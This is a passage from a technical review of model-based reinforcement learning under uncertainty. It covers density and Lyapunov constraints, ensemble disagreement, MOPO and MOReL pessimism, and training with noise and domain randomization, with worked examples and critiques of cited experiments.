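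The penalty also helped agents that learned from scratch with a single network instead of an ensemble. With DEEN, the half-cheetah ran well after 20,000 steps, or under 17 minutes of experience, and the ant walked reasonably well after 4,000 steps. With longer training on the half-cheetah, PETS and the best model-free methods overtook this approach. Both papers suggest that the cause may be a lack of exploration, because a planner that avoids unfamiliar transitions collects little new data. The penalty is more suitable for planning from a fixed dataset or controlling a dangerous machine than for training an agent that still has much to learn.

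Choosing α is also difficult in practice. The DEEN experiments used values from 0.001 to 0.05, and the results were sensitive to α, the noise scale and the length of training. The planner can also exploit errors in the density network itself. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues argued that a DAE avoids this because it learns the gradient of the log density directly, but the later paper reports that such direct estimates are less robust than those derived from an energy.

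All these robot tasks have deterministic transitions, so the returns are little evidence of how well the planner handles process noise. The first paper does mention that a planner that fixes its whole action sequence in advance cannot allow for later corrections, which can make it too pessimistic when outcomes are uncertain.

### Dead ends

A density penalty is computed separately for each transition, so it can be low for an action that is common in the data but leads to a state where every available action is rare. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which planning further ahead doesn't reliably help.

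Suppose an agent stands at position 0 on a line and earns more for moving right than for moving left, and its planner looks ten steps ahead. In the data, each step left from 0 to −10 has probability 1/22, as do each step right from 0 to +10 and staying still at −10. But at +10 the data collector tried 1,000 different actions, so each of those has a probability of only 1/22,000.

If the planner requires a probability of at least 1/22 at each step, ten steps to the right satisfy the requirement and earn the most. After the first step, the data contain no way back, because every recorded action between +1 and +9 is a step to the right. The agent ends up at +10, where every available action is unfamiliar. A planner that looked 11 steps ahead would avoid this trap, but Kang and colleagues show that a similar trap exists for every planning horizon.

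Their solution borrows from control theory. A control Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that the controller can always keep from rising, much like the height of a ball in a bowl. Kang and colleagues define a Lyapunov density model (LDM) as a function G(s, a) that satisfies two conditions in a system with deterministic dynamics s' = f(s, a):

1. For every state and action, some next action a' exists such that G(f(s, a), a') ≤ G(s, a).
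2. For every state and action, G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a), where P is the density of the training data.

Suppose the agent takes an action with G(s, a) ≤ −log c. The second condition implies that the density of that state and action is at least c. The first condition guarantees that an action exists at the next step for which G is no higher. If the agent always chooses such an action, the same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never leaves the region where the density is at least c.

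The least restrictive function of this kind is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [max over t of −log P(s_t, a_t)].

It gives the lowest density the agent will encounter if it acts as well as possible from then on. To compute it, the program starts with G = −log P and repeatedly applies the update

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), min over a' of γG(f(s, a), a')}.

This resembles Q-learning, which computes the value of each action from that of the next one, but a maximum replaces the sum of rewards. In the example, −log P is 3.1 along both paths and 10.0 at the dead end. The first update raises G for the last step to the right to 10.0. After ten updates, G is also 10.0 for the first step to the right, but still 3.1 for the first step to the left. A planner with a limit of 4 on G therefore goes left from the start.

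For larger problems, Kang and colleagues estimate P with a normalizing flow and jointly train a network for G and a policy network that minimizes G. They take the next state from the recorded transitions, so this part of the training needs no dynamics model. The MPC planner then maximizes its predicted reward subject to G(s, a) ≤ −log c at every planned step. If none of its candidate actions meets this constraint, it uses the policy network instead.

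### Tests of the constraint

Kang and colleagues compared four versions of the same planner: one with an LDM constraint, one with a plain density constraint, one with a limit on the variance among five dynamics models, and one with no constraint. Each version learned from a fixed dataset. The three tasks were to move a one-legged hopper to a given position, land a lunar lander on a given pad, and keep a simulated patient's blood glucose close to 140 by choosing insulin doses.

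The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. The density and variance constraints did better, but the LDM gave the highest median reward over five training runs on all three tasks, both at each method's best threshold and in total over a range of thresholds.

When the threshold c was low, the planner exploited the model and the hopper fell. With an intermediate c, the hopper reached its target by hopping. With a high c, it stood still, which kept it close to the data but accomplished nothing. No theory gives the useful range, so an engineer has to find it by testing, and each test with a low threshold risks a failure.

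Two details in the appendices weaken the comparison. All the planners looked only one step ahead, where a plain density constraint is most short-sighted, so the tests don't show how much of the LDM's advantage would remain if the planners looked the more usual 10 or 20 steps ahead. For the hopper and the lander, the team also assigned low densities by hand to states in which a run ended early, such as after a fall. The LDM learned from these labels, whereas the plain density constraint apparently used the flow's own output, so part of the LDM's success may come from the added information about failures.

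The glucose result also has a weaker theoretical basis. The team used γ = 0.9 there, and with any γ below 1 the limit on the density loosens over time. Even if all the networks fit perfectly, the guarantee after t steps is only

log P(s_t, a_t) ≥ γ⁻ᵗ log c.

With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the guaranteed probability after 20 steps is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too low to offer any protection. Errors in fitting G weaken the guarantee further.

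### The guarantee in a stochastic environment

The proof requires deterministic dynamics because the first condition concerns one known next state, f(s, a). If several next states are possible, a good next action may exist for some of them and not for others. If the agent has a 1% chance at each step of landing in a state with no familiar action, it has a 37% chance of avoiding such states for 100 steps, however carefully it chooses among familiar actions.

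The training procedure also hides such risks because Kang and colleagues fit G with squared error, which moves G towards the average of the targets when the recorded next states vary. If an action leads to a dead end with a target of 10.0 with probability 0.01, and otherwise to a state with a target of 3.1, G learns about 3.2, and a planner with a limit of 4 accepts the action. The same averaging makes a deterministic model predict 0 for the fork.

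In an appendix, Kang and colleagues extend the analysis to an agent that observes only part of the state, so a deterministic system can look random to it. They replace the next observation with its expected value and show that the LDM still helps to bound the chance of staying near the data under these expected transitions, with an extra error term that grows with the variability of the observations. For the fork, the expected transition leads to 0, but the system actually moves to −1 or +1, so the guarantee is of little use.

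Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, build the average into the definition. Their version of the first condition is

G(s, a) ≥ γE[min over a' of G(s', a')],

where the expectation runs over random next states. Their method, SAS, uses a transformer that learned from recorded data. Before acting, it imagines several trajectories, selects segments that meet the Lyapunov condition and places them in its own input as examples to follow. On simulated robot and navigation tasks, SAS reduced safety costs and failures by up to a factor of two while keeping or improving the return.

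Han, Kim and Lee also state that G cannot rise along a feasible trajectory, but their condition doesn't imply this for individual random transitions. Suppose G is 1.5 and an action leads to a state with G = 1 99% of the time and to one with G = 50 the other 1%. The average is 1.49, so the condition holds with γ = 1, even though one attempt in a hundred ends far outside the data.

If G is never negative and its average never rises, then by a standard result from probability theory, the chance of G ever exceeding a level λ is still at most its starting value divided by λ. If G starts at 1, for example, it has at most a 25% chance of ever exceeding 4. With γ = 0.99, even this bound fails, because the condition allows the average of G to grow by about 1% per step, or by a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps.

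A stricter definition could replace the expectation with the worst possible next state. That would restore the original proof when disturbances have a known limit, such as a maximum wind speed. With Gaussian noise it would rule out almost everything, because any state is reachable with some small probability.

The LDM is still a reasonable way to look ahead for dead ends even without a proof, and other methods of this kind also lack one. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) trains a filter that takes camera images as input and adjusts a controller's actions to keep the system away from unfamiliar states. The paper reports encouraging results in simulated navigation and driving, but acknowledges that the system is not guaranteed to stay in states covered by the data.

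### From denoising to generative models

Diffusion models extend the idea behind the DAE by learning to remove noise at many levels. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and Chou, 2023) uses this to pull plans back towards the data. A network learns the gradient of the log density at different amounts of blurring, and the planner reduces the blurring as it improves a plan. Heavy blurring gives the planner a useful direction even far from the data, while light blurring preserves the gaps between separate groups of transitions. In the fork, a plan that starts slightly to one side of 0 would move to the nearer branch once the blurring was light enough.

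Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, compared several density models in the same agent. Their method, GORMPO, trains a policy on simulated transitions as MBPO does, but learns only from a fixed dataset. It lowers each predicted reward by

λ · tanh(max(τ − log p(s', a), 0)).

Transitions whose log density is above the threshold τ incur no penalty. Below τ, the penalty rises quickly and levels off at λ, reaching 76% of λ at one nat below the threshold and over 99% at three. Capping the penalty makes it easier to swap density models, whose log densities can have very different scales. The threshold also reduces the unfair penalty on randomness, because a noisy but well-recorded action is not penalized as long as its outcomes stay above τ.

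GORMPO's density covers the next state and the action but not the starting state. In the fork, it would therefore flag a prediction of 0 only if the same action rarely leads to 0 from other states. It could also fail to flag a prediction that a robot jumps across a room after a gentle push, if the data contain gentle pushes that moved the robot to the same spot from nearby.

The team tested five types of density model: kernel density estimation (which places a small bell curve on each data point), a variational autoencoder, the flow model RealNVP, a diffusion model and a neural ODE. The tasks included standard control benchmarks with sparse data and a real medical dataset in which cases of inadequate treatment were rare. When the dynamics were stable, better detection of unfamiliar transitions generally led to better policies. When the dynamics were uncertain, cruder density models that penalized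 more heavily did better. An accurate density estimate is therefore not enough in a noisy environment, but the comparison doesn't show whether the cruder models did better because of the heavier penalty or some other feature.

The theory behind GORMPO has a similar limit. Tumay and colleagues prove that the policy's real return cannot fall far below its penalized return in the model, but they assume that the dynamics model's error is at most a constant times the expected density penalty, plus a small remainder. This means that predictions near the data must be good. A deterministic model that predicts the average outcome of a random action violates this assumption if that average is a familiar state.

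Another option is to stop relying on the model where the density looks low, without changing the reward. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Lee, 2026) does this in DreamerV3. The agent follows an imagined trajectory while tracking a rough measure of how the density changes along it. When this measure suggests that the density is too low, the agent stops adding up predicted rewards and uses its value network to estimate the rest. A softer version gradually shifts weight from the predicted rewards to the value estimate. On continuous-control tasks and Atari Pong, the method learned faster and reached higher final scores than versions with a fixed horizon.

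Gupta and Lee caution that their measure comes from an auxiliary network, not from the distribution that generates the imagined states, and that a low value does not prove that a prediction is wrong. Stopping early also replaces errors in the model with errors in the value network, which learned from the same limited experience.

A flow can also serve as the dynamics model, as in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026). Its planner ranks action sequences by predicted return or distance to a goal, not by density. Scoring such a model's samples with its own conditional density would add little protection, because a confidently wrong model assigns high density to its own wrong predictions. The check has to come from a source whose estimates can differ from the model's, such as a separate density estimate or a second dynamics model.

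## Ensembles and penalties for model uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty can be estimated by training an ensemble of dynamics networks, often five, on the same transitions and measuring how much their predictions disagree. The predictions are close where data are plentiful, because all the networks have to fit the same data, but they can differ where data are scarce.

### Measuring disagreement

To make the networks differ, the program gives each one different random starting weights and its own bootstrapped dataset, created by drawing N transitions at random with replacement from the N recorded. Each dataset therefore repeats some transitions and omits about 37% of the recorded ones.

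Suppose each of K networks predicts a Gaussian, with mean μₖ and variance σₖ² for network k, and let μ̄ be the average of the means. If the program picks a network at random and samples a next state from it, the variance of the result is

Var[s'] = (1/K) Σ σₖ² + (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)².

The average of the predicted variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

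Suppose five networks are trained on a few transitions near 0 from the machine whose state changes by a factor of 1.1 per step, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. They all predict the right amount of noise, but they estimate the factor as 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3.

| State | Predicted means | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 | 7% |
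| 2 | 1.8 to 2.6 | 0.0025 | 0.08 | 97% |

A single network from this ensemble would give the same uncertainty in both states, but the five together show that the prediction at 2 is mostly a guess.

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the networks share. Five networks trained with squared error on thousands of transitions from the fork will all predict 0, so their predictions will barely differ even though that outcome is impossible. Networks trained in a noise-free simulator will likewise all predict that there is no noise. Similar networks may also extrapolate in similar ways, so low disagreement far from the data doesn't prove that a prediction is accurate.

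### PETS

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, combined an ensemble with networks that each output a Gaussian. Their controller, PETS, plans as follows:

1. Train five networks on bootstrapped versions of the data, using maximum likelihood.
2. Propose action sequences with the cross-entropy method.
3. For each sequence, place 20 simulated copies of the system, called particles, at the current state and assign each particle to a network.
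4. Move each particle forward by sampling from its network's prediction at every step.
5. Average the total reward over the particles, improve the proposed sequences, execute the first action of the best one and plan again.

Averaging limits how much a sequence can benefit from an error in any one network. In the earlier example, the best of 100 equally good sequences looked about 2.5 too good when the errors had a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five networks with independent errors of that size would reduce this to about 1.1. The real improvement is smaller because the networks share much of their data. Twenty particles are also too few to find rare accidents reliably, since a fall with a probability of 1% appears in none of them 82% of the time.

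In one version of PETS, each particle keeps the same network for the whole simulation, and in another it switches to a randomly chosen network at every step. Keeping the network lets a consistent error build up. If the machine starts at 0.1 and runs for ten steps without control or noise, the five networks' predictions range from 0.03 to 1.38, with a standard deviation of 0.49. With random switching, high and low factors partly cancel out, and the standard deviation is 0.11. Keeping the network also makes it possible to separate the two types of uncertainty after many steps. The average spread among particles with the same network measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread between the networks' averages measures epistemic uncertainty.

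Chua and colleagues also had to restrict each predicted variance to the range found on the training data. Training does not constrain the variances in unfamiliar states, where they sometimes fell almost to zero and sometimes grew without limit. With the restriction in place, an exceptionally large variance can no longer indicate an unfamiliar state, so the disagreement between networks becomes more important.

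On four simulated tasks, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a leading model-free method at the time, in fewer than 100 trials. On the half-cheetah it needed about an eighth as much data as SAC. The team then tested simpler versions of the method. Ensembles of Gaussian networks did best on every task except cartpole, followed by single Gaussian networks, ensembles of deterministic networks and single deterministic networks. These simulators have no process noise, so the Gaussian networks' advantage probably came from how they train, as in the Acrobot experiment of Kégl and colleagues.

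In a separate test, Chua and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the robot's actions, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the action range. The Gaussian ensemble performed better and more consistently than deterministic networks. On cartpole with 10% noise, consistently good results generally required both the Gaussian ensemble and a planner that used its uncertainty. This is direct evidence that the method helps in a stochastic environment, although the noise was Gaussian, like the networks' predictions. Adding networks to the ensemble would not help with the fork, since each would learn the same broad Gaussian.

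PETS averages over the networks' predictions as if one network were correct and each were equally likely to be that one, and it doesn't penalize uncertainty. It can therefore still choose an unfamiliar action if enough networks overestimate that action's return.

### Calculating the spread instead of sampling it

A planner can also calculate how uncertainty spreads without drawing particles. In moment matching, it replaces each predicted distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, then passes that Gaussian to the next step. Deisenroth and Rasmussen used this method in PILCO (2011), which learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process and improves a policy using the predicted distributions. The calculation has no sampling noise, but it loses the shape of the distribution, so a distribution with separate peaks becomes a single bell curve.

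Chua and colleagues tested a planner of this type with a Gaussian process. It slightly outperformed PETS on cartpole but needed too much computation for the other three tasks. Moment matching with neural networks also worked on small tasks but was unreliable on the half-cheetah.

*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (Sharma and Precup, 2026) applies the idea to a single step. The paper's agent, MoCA, trains its value estimates towards the target r + γE[V(s')]. It first merges an ensemble's predictions into one Gaussian, using the variance decomposition above. Calculating the expected value exactly requires two further restrictions.

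The value of an action normally depends on the best action in each possible next state, which makes the average hard to calculate. MoCA therefore represents the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½(a − m(s))ᵀP(s)(a − m(s)),

where m(s) is the preferred action and P(s) determines how quickly value falls away from it. The best action then always has the value V(s). Next, MoCA builds V from bell-shaped bumps. With one state variable, a bump of height w centred on c has the form w·exp(−½λ(s − c)²), where a larger λ makes it narrower. If the next state is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the bump's expected value is

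w / √(1 + λσ²) · exp(−½λ(μ − c)² / (1 + λσ²)).

For example, suppose being at 0 is worth 1 and λ = 100, so the value falls quickly on either side. One action leads to 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and another to 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A planner that uses only the means values them at 1 and 0.61 and chooses the noisier action. The formula gives 0.32 and 0.60, so the steadier action is better.

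Sharma and Precup tested MoCA on Cartpole with Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 0.025 or 0.05, and in a third setting where the noise grew up to 0.05 as the state moved away from its normal range. They compared it with SAC, a model-free version of their own agent and a version that used only the predicted mean. Over ten runs per method, MoCA had the highest final return in all three settings, with a larger lead at 0.05 than at 0.025. On a pendulum task, it also did clearly better than versions that estimated the same average from 4 or 16 samples.

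However, Sharma and Precup added all this noise to the observations and left the physics deterministic. A filter that combines several readings can remove some of this noise, but it can't undo process noise, such as the push of a gust. The results therefore support averaging over uncertain predictions when sensors are noisy, but they are much weaker evidence for doing so under process noise. Both tasks also have few state variables, and the number of bumps needed for an accurate V grows quickly as variables are added.

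Even an exact average over a model's predicted outcomes will be wrong if the model is wrong. To limit model exploitation, MoCA queries its model only on states and actions in the recorded data, so it doesn't address how an agent should treat actions outside that data.

### Pessimism with a fixed dataset

An agent that keeps collecting data will eventually try an action whose value its model overestimates, and the result can correct the model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, so the error remains. A common response is to lower the estimated value of actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain.

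Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, do this by replacing the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent then trains much like MBPO, on short simulations that start from recorded states.

MOPO's theory uses a variant of the simulation lemma, with runs that follow the model first and the real system afterwards. The error in a policy's estimated return then depends on the states the policy visits in the model, so MOPO can add up the penalty during its simulations. If u(s, a) is at least the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions for every state and action, rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and λ = γR_max/(1−γ), then the penalized return in the model is never higher than the real return.

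Let U(π) be the expected discounted sum of u over policy π's runs in the model. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy π̂ with the highest penalized return satisfies

J*(π̂) ≥ J*(π) − 2λU(π)

for every policy π. One λU(π) allows for the model underestimating π, and the other is the penalty itself. The policy that collected the data should have a small U(π), because the model learned from its transitions, so MOPO should do almost as well as that policy or better. But the bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and u = 0.001 everywhere, the possible loss is 19.8 when the highest possible return is 100.

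Under continuous noise, a deterministic model would incur the maximum penalty for every action. In a task that can't end early, this doesn't affect the choice between policies. Yu and colleagues also give a version of the theory for smooth value functions. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which can distinguish small errors from large ones.

*MOReL* takes a stricter approach. *MOReL* (2020) divides all pairs of states and actions into a known and an unknown region and adds a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave. The modified model is

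P̃(s' | s, a) = P̂(s' | s, a) if (s, a) is known,
P̃(HALT | s, a) = 1 if (s, a) is unknown.

HALT has a low reward, so a good policy in this model avoids the unknown region. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, in practice, a pair counts as unknown if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

The low reward matters because it keeps the agent from preferring to halt. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction with a reward of 0 after the halt. With that reward, if every ordinary step earned −1, halting would be the best possible result, and the agent would seek out the unknown region. *MOReL* therefore often gives HALT a large negative reward.

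*MOReL*'s guarantee compares its policy with the best possible one. *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) lists three sources of loss: the difference between the real and recorded starting states, the largest model error in the known region, and the number of steps T before the best policy would enter the unknown region. The third loss is proportional to γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is 0.90 for T = 10 and 0.05 for T = 300. The guarantee requires a detector that never classifies a badly modelled state-action pair as known. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the original analyses of MOPO and *MOReL* also assume a known reward function.

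A soft penalty allows brief risks. Suppose a robot has to take one unfamiliar step to reach an area where it can get a reward of 50. If u = 0.2 for that step and λ = 5, MOPO subtracts 1 and the robot goes ahead. With MOReL, the robot never goes there if the step's uncertainty is above the threshold. This protects the robot if the step leads off a ledge, but the robot misses the reward if the step is safe.

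### When the penalty treats noise as ignorance

MOPO's guarantee requires an upper bound on the model's error, which nobody can calculate for an unknown system. Yu and colleagues instead use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which they intend to cover both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They say this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" and choose λ by testing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as ensemble disagreement, which measures only epistemic uncertainty, but MOPO itself doesn't use that formula.

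The difference matters in a stochastic environment. In the earlier example, the fork earns 1 wherever it lands, and a steadier action earns 0.5. After 10,000 trials of each, the networks have learned to predict both actions well, but the predicted standard deviation is still 1.02 for the fork and 0.2 for the steadier action. MOPO therefore rejects the fork, the better action, whenever λ exceeds about 0.61, and more data would not reduce the penalty. The networks' predicted means would differ by only about 0.01, so a penalty based on that disagreement would almost disappear.

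The theory requires no penalty for noise that the model predicts correctly, since the model's error there is zero. An unnecessarily large u still gives a valid lower bound on the return, but it increases U(π) and weakens the guarantee. An engineer may have good reason to avoid noisy actions, for example if a bad outcome would destroy the robot. But the reward or a separate measure of risk should account for that, because the spread of possible outcomes doesn't measure how harmful they are.

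*MOReL*'s detector can make the same mistake. The survey's formula measures the average distance between next states sampled from two networks. Even if both networks predict the same Gaussian, their samples differ by about 1.13σ on average, so enough noise will push an action the networks have learned well over the threshold. Comparing the predicted means avoids this.

Yu and colleagues tested both types of penalty on four tasks. Two used mixed data from a standard benchmark. In the other two, the agent learned from recordings of ordinary running and then had to jump or run at an angle.

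| Penalty | Half-cheetah, mixed data | Walker, mixed data | Half-cheetah jump | Ant at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

Either penalty made a large difference on the two new tasks, where MOPO also beat the best recorded run. On the half-cheetah with mixed data, the average return was the same with or without a penalty. Predicted spread did somewhat better than disagreement on the new tasks. But these simulators are deterministic, so a large predicted spread can only mean that the network fits the motion badly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much penalizing predicted spread lowers the return when the noise is real.

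In practice, the method can also perform far worse than the theory suggests. On a hopper dataset that combined expert and less skilled runs, MOPO scored 23.7, where 100 is expert level. MBPO, which has no penalty, scored 56.0, and imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that uncertainty penalties were good at detecting large prediction errors but worse at detecting distance from the data. Prediction error and distance from the data differ because a network can generalize well to some unfamiliar states. This gives uncertainty penalties an advantage over a density penalty, which would discourage those states anyway.

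### An ensemble that collided more often

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, presents a case in which uncertainty was a poor indicator of safety. A simulated robot had to cross a 10 by 10 metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It sensed its surroundings with a lidar that measured distances along 32 beams, and a collision ended the episode.

Wang trained four types of model on the same 200 episodes, or about 57,000 transitions. The residual model adds a learned correction to a simple physics formula, and the ensemble averages the predictions of three residual models. The same planner used each model to compare 50 sequences of ten actions. The table gives the error after ten predicted steps and the collision rate over 200 test episodes.

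| Model | Squared error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state-space model | 0.720 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.898 | 38% |
| Residual | 1.176 | 18% |
| Learned without physics | 1.470 | 14% |

The ensemble predicted better than the model without physics but collided almost three times as often. It also collided twice as often as a single residual model, with similar results in all four repetitions. Wang does not specifically explain this result. Averaging three predicted paths may produce a path that no network predicts, as in the fork, but the experiment does not test this.

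More accurate predictions did not generally help. When Wang increased the training data for the model without physics from 25 to 400 episodes, its error fell from 3.42 to 1.01, but collisions only fell from 16% to 14%. Wang argues that a planner only compares candidates, so an error that affects all of them equally, such as one caused by a hidden obstacle, doesn't change their order. A simpler reason may be that, unless Wang added a risk term, the planner's objective included only the predicted distance to the goal and a small penalty for effort, so passing close to an obstacle did not worsen a path's score.

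A second experiment added such a term without changing the model or planner. The minimum lidar distance is the smallest gap between the planned path and the obstacles at their current positions. Time to collision measures how soon that gap becomes too small. The collision predictor is a small network trained on about 50,000 examples, each labelled by whether a collision followed.

| Risk term | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
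|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Minimum lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Wang argues that model uncertainty and danger occur in different places. The networks' predictions differed most in open areas with little data, while obstacles that the robot had already seen were easy to predict. The correlation between this disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11 overall and −0.06 near moving obstacles. A planner that avoids uncertainty may therefore choose a narrow but predictable corridor over open ground.

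The low correlations are good evidence that uncertainty can't replace a measure of danger in this task. The evidence that the penalty caused more collisions is weaker. Each rate comes from 200 episodes, and if the episodes were independent, a rise from 26% to 34% would have a p-value of about 0.08. Wang used the same starting conditions for each setting, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but he reports one only for the difference between model uncertainty and the collision predictor. The 26% baseline also doesn't match the collision rate of any model in the first experiment.

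The comparison also favours the other signals, because they describe obstacles directly and the original cost did not. MOPO adds its penalty to a reward that is already supposed to include the harm. A fairer test would include collisions in the cost, then measure whether adding an uncertainty penalty reduces them further. The results come from one navigation task and an ensemble of three networks. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better when the robot can observe the full state and the dynamics are smooth.

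*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) supports the use of penalties. It trained policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal D on recordings of an expert controller and penalized epistemic uncertainty. A penalty weight of λ = 1.0 gave good results. At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model by exploiting the model's errors, and at 2.0 or above it became too cautious. In this study, the policy already had a reward for its task, which was to follow a commanded velocity, and the penalty only had to keep it where the model's predictions were reliable.

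## Training with noise, random variation and worst-case dynamics

An engineer can change the training environment instead of penalizing uncertainty when a planner or policy scores its actions. Strategies that work only when everything goes exactly as predicted then fail during training. The engineer can add random noise, vary physical parameters between episodes, or introduce an opponent that searches for the policy's weaknesses. These methods also work for policies that learn directly in a simulator, without a dynamics model.

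### How much noise a simulator needs

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested different amounts of noise in a simulator of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They built the simulator from measurements of the robot's sensors and motors, then evolved neural networks to control the simulated robot using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the better members of a population. One task was to cover ground quickly without hitting obstacles, and the other was to drive to a lamp.

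The simulator had no noise, Gaussian noise with the standard deviation measured on the real robot, or Gaussian noise with twice that standard deviation. For each task and noise level, the team evolved networks in five separate runs and copied them to the real robot. They scored how good the behaviour was in simulation and how closely the real robot matched it. The table gives average scores out of 10.

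| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Without noise, evolution could produce strategies that depended on exact repetition. One network always turned the simulated robot by exactly 90 degrees, which took it repeatedly around the arena and earned a high score. The angle of the real robot's turns varied slightly, and because the network could not detect objects on one side, the robot ran into them.

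Too much noise caused a different problem, because a network could come to rely on it. One network steered towards the lamp using two sensors, but when the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings were slightly too low to drive it forward. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, so the robot still advanced. The real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed into the wall. Strong noise also made selection less reliable, because each fitness score came from only two 20-second trials, so the same network could do well in one evaluation and badly in the next.

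The averages are weak evidence, since the team judged the behaviour themselves and the individual scores overlap. One lamp-seeking network evolved without noise scored 8 for its match with reality, higher than two of the five evolved with realistic noise. The experiment also changed sensor and motor noise together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of process noise. The two failed networks are more convincing, because in each case the wrong noise level allowed a strategy to succeed in simulation that could not work on the real robot.

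Adding noise can also make a simulator crash. For example, a random push might place a robot's foot inside the floor, where the physics engine cannot calculate the next state. The simplest response is to discard the push and draw another, but this wastes computation if many pushes fail. *Coping With Simulators That Don't Always Return* (Warrington and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a normalizing flow to propose pushes that are unlikely to crash the simulator. It does this to fit deterministic simulators to noisy data, not to train controllers. Using the method to train a controller could exclude violent pushes that the policy needs to practise on.

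### Noise and domain randomization

Domain randomization varies physical constants such as mass and friction, usually by drawing new values for each training episode, as *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) explains. The values then stay fixed until the episode ends, so if the simulator has no other randomness, the dynamics within each episode are deterministic.

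Suppose a robot walks 20 steps along a ledge, and at each step a gust pushes it sideways by a normally distributed distance with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 cm. The robot returns to its line after each gust. If that line is 1 cm from the edge, the robot has a 42% chance of falling at each step and will almost certainly fall before the end of the walk. If the line is 20 cm from the edge, the chance of falling during the whole walk is about 0.06%. A policy trained with these gusts will learn to walk farther from the edge.

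Suppose the engineer instead draws one push at the start of each episode and applies it at every step. Over many episodes, the pushes have the same distribution as before. But a policy with memory can measure the push on the first step, while it is still far from the edge, and cancel it exactly from then on. It can therefore walk 1 cm from the edge in every episode without falling, and training will favour that path if it is the shortest. A policy without memory would have to stay farther from the edge, because it could not use earlier steps to identify the push.

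Training with noise also leaves the policy with little experience of steady disturbances. The average of 20 independent gusts has a standard deviation of only 1.1 cm, so the policy will almost never experience a steady push of 5 cm per step. If the real robot has a crooked leg that causes such a drift, the policy may correct it too weakly.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, states that domain randomization can reduce every kind of gap between simulation and reality. This is plausible only if the term includes noise that changes during an episode, as it often does in practice. For example, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025), which trains a controller for a small aircraft, lists both sensor noise and varied physical parameters as parts of domain randomization. Training starts with little observation noise and aerodynamic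 uncertainty and increases both as the task gets harder.

Studies that combine randomized simulator parameters with noise make it difficult to tell which one helped. In *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022), a legged robot moved shakily when its policy had trained without randomization. The training that fixed this varied friction, controller gains and the shape of the feet, but it also added observation noise. *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields* (2025) uses something closer to process noise, adding Gaussian noise and a delay to a drone's commands and redrawing both at random intervals during the flight. However, all the training strategies it compares include the noise and delay, so the comparison doesn't measure their effect.

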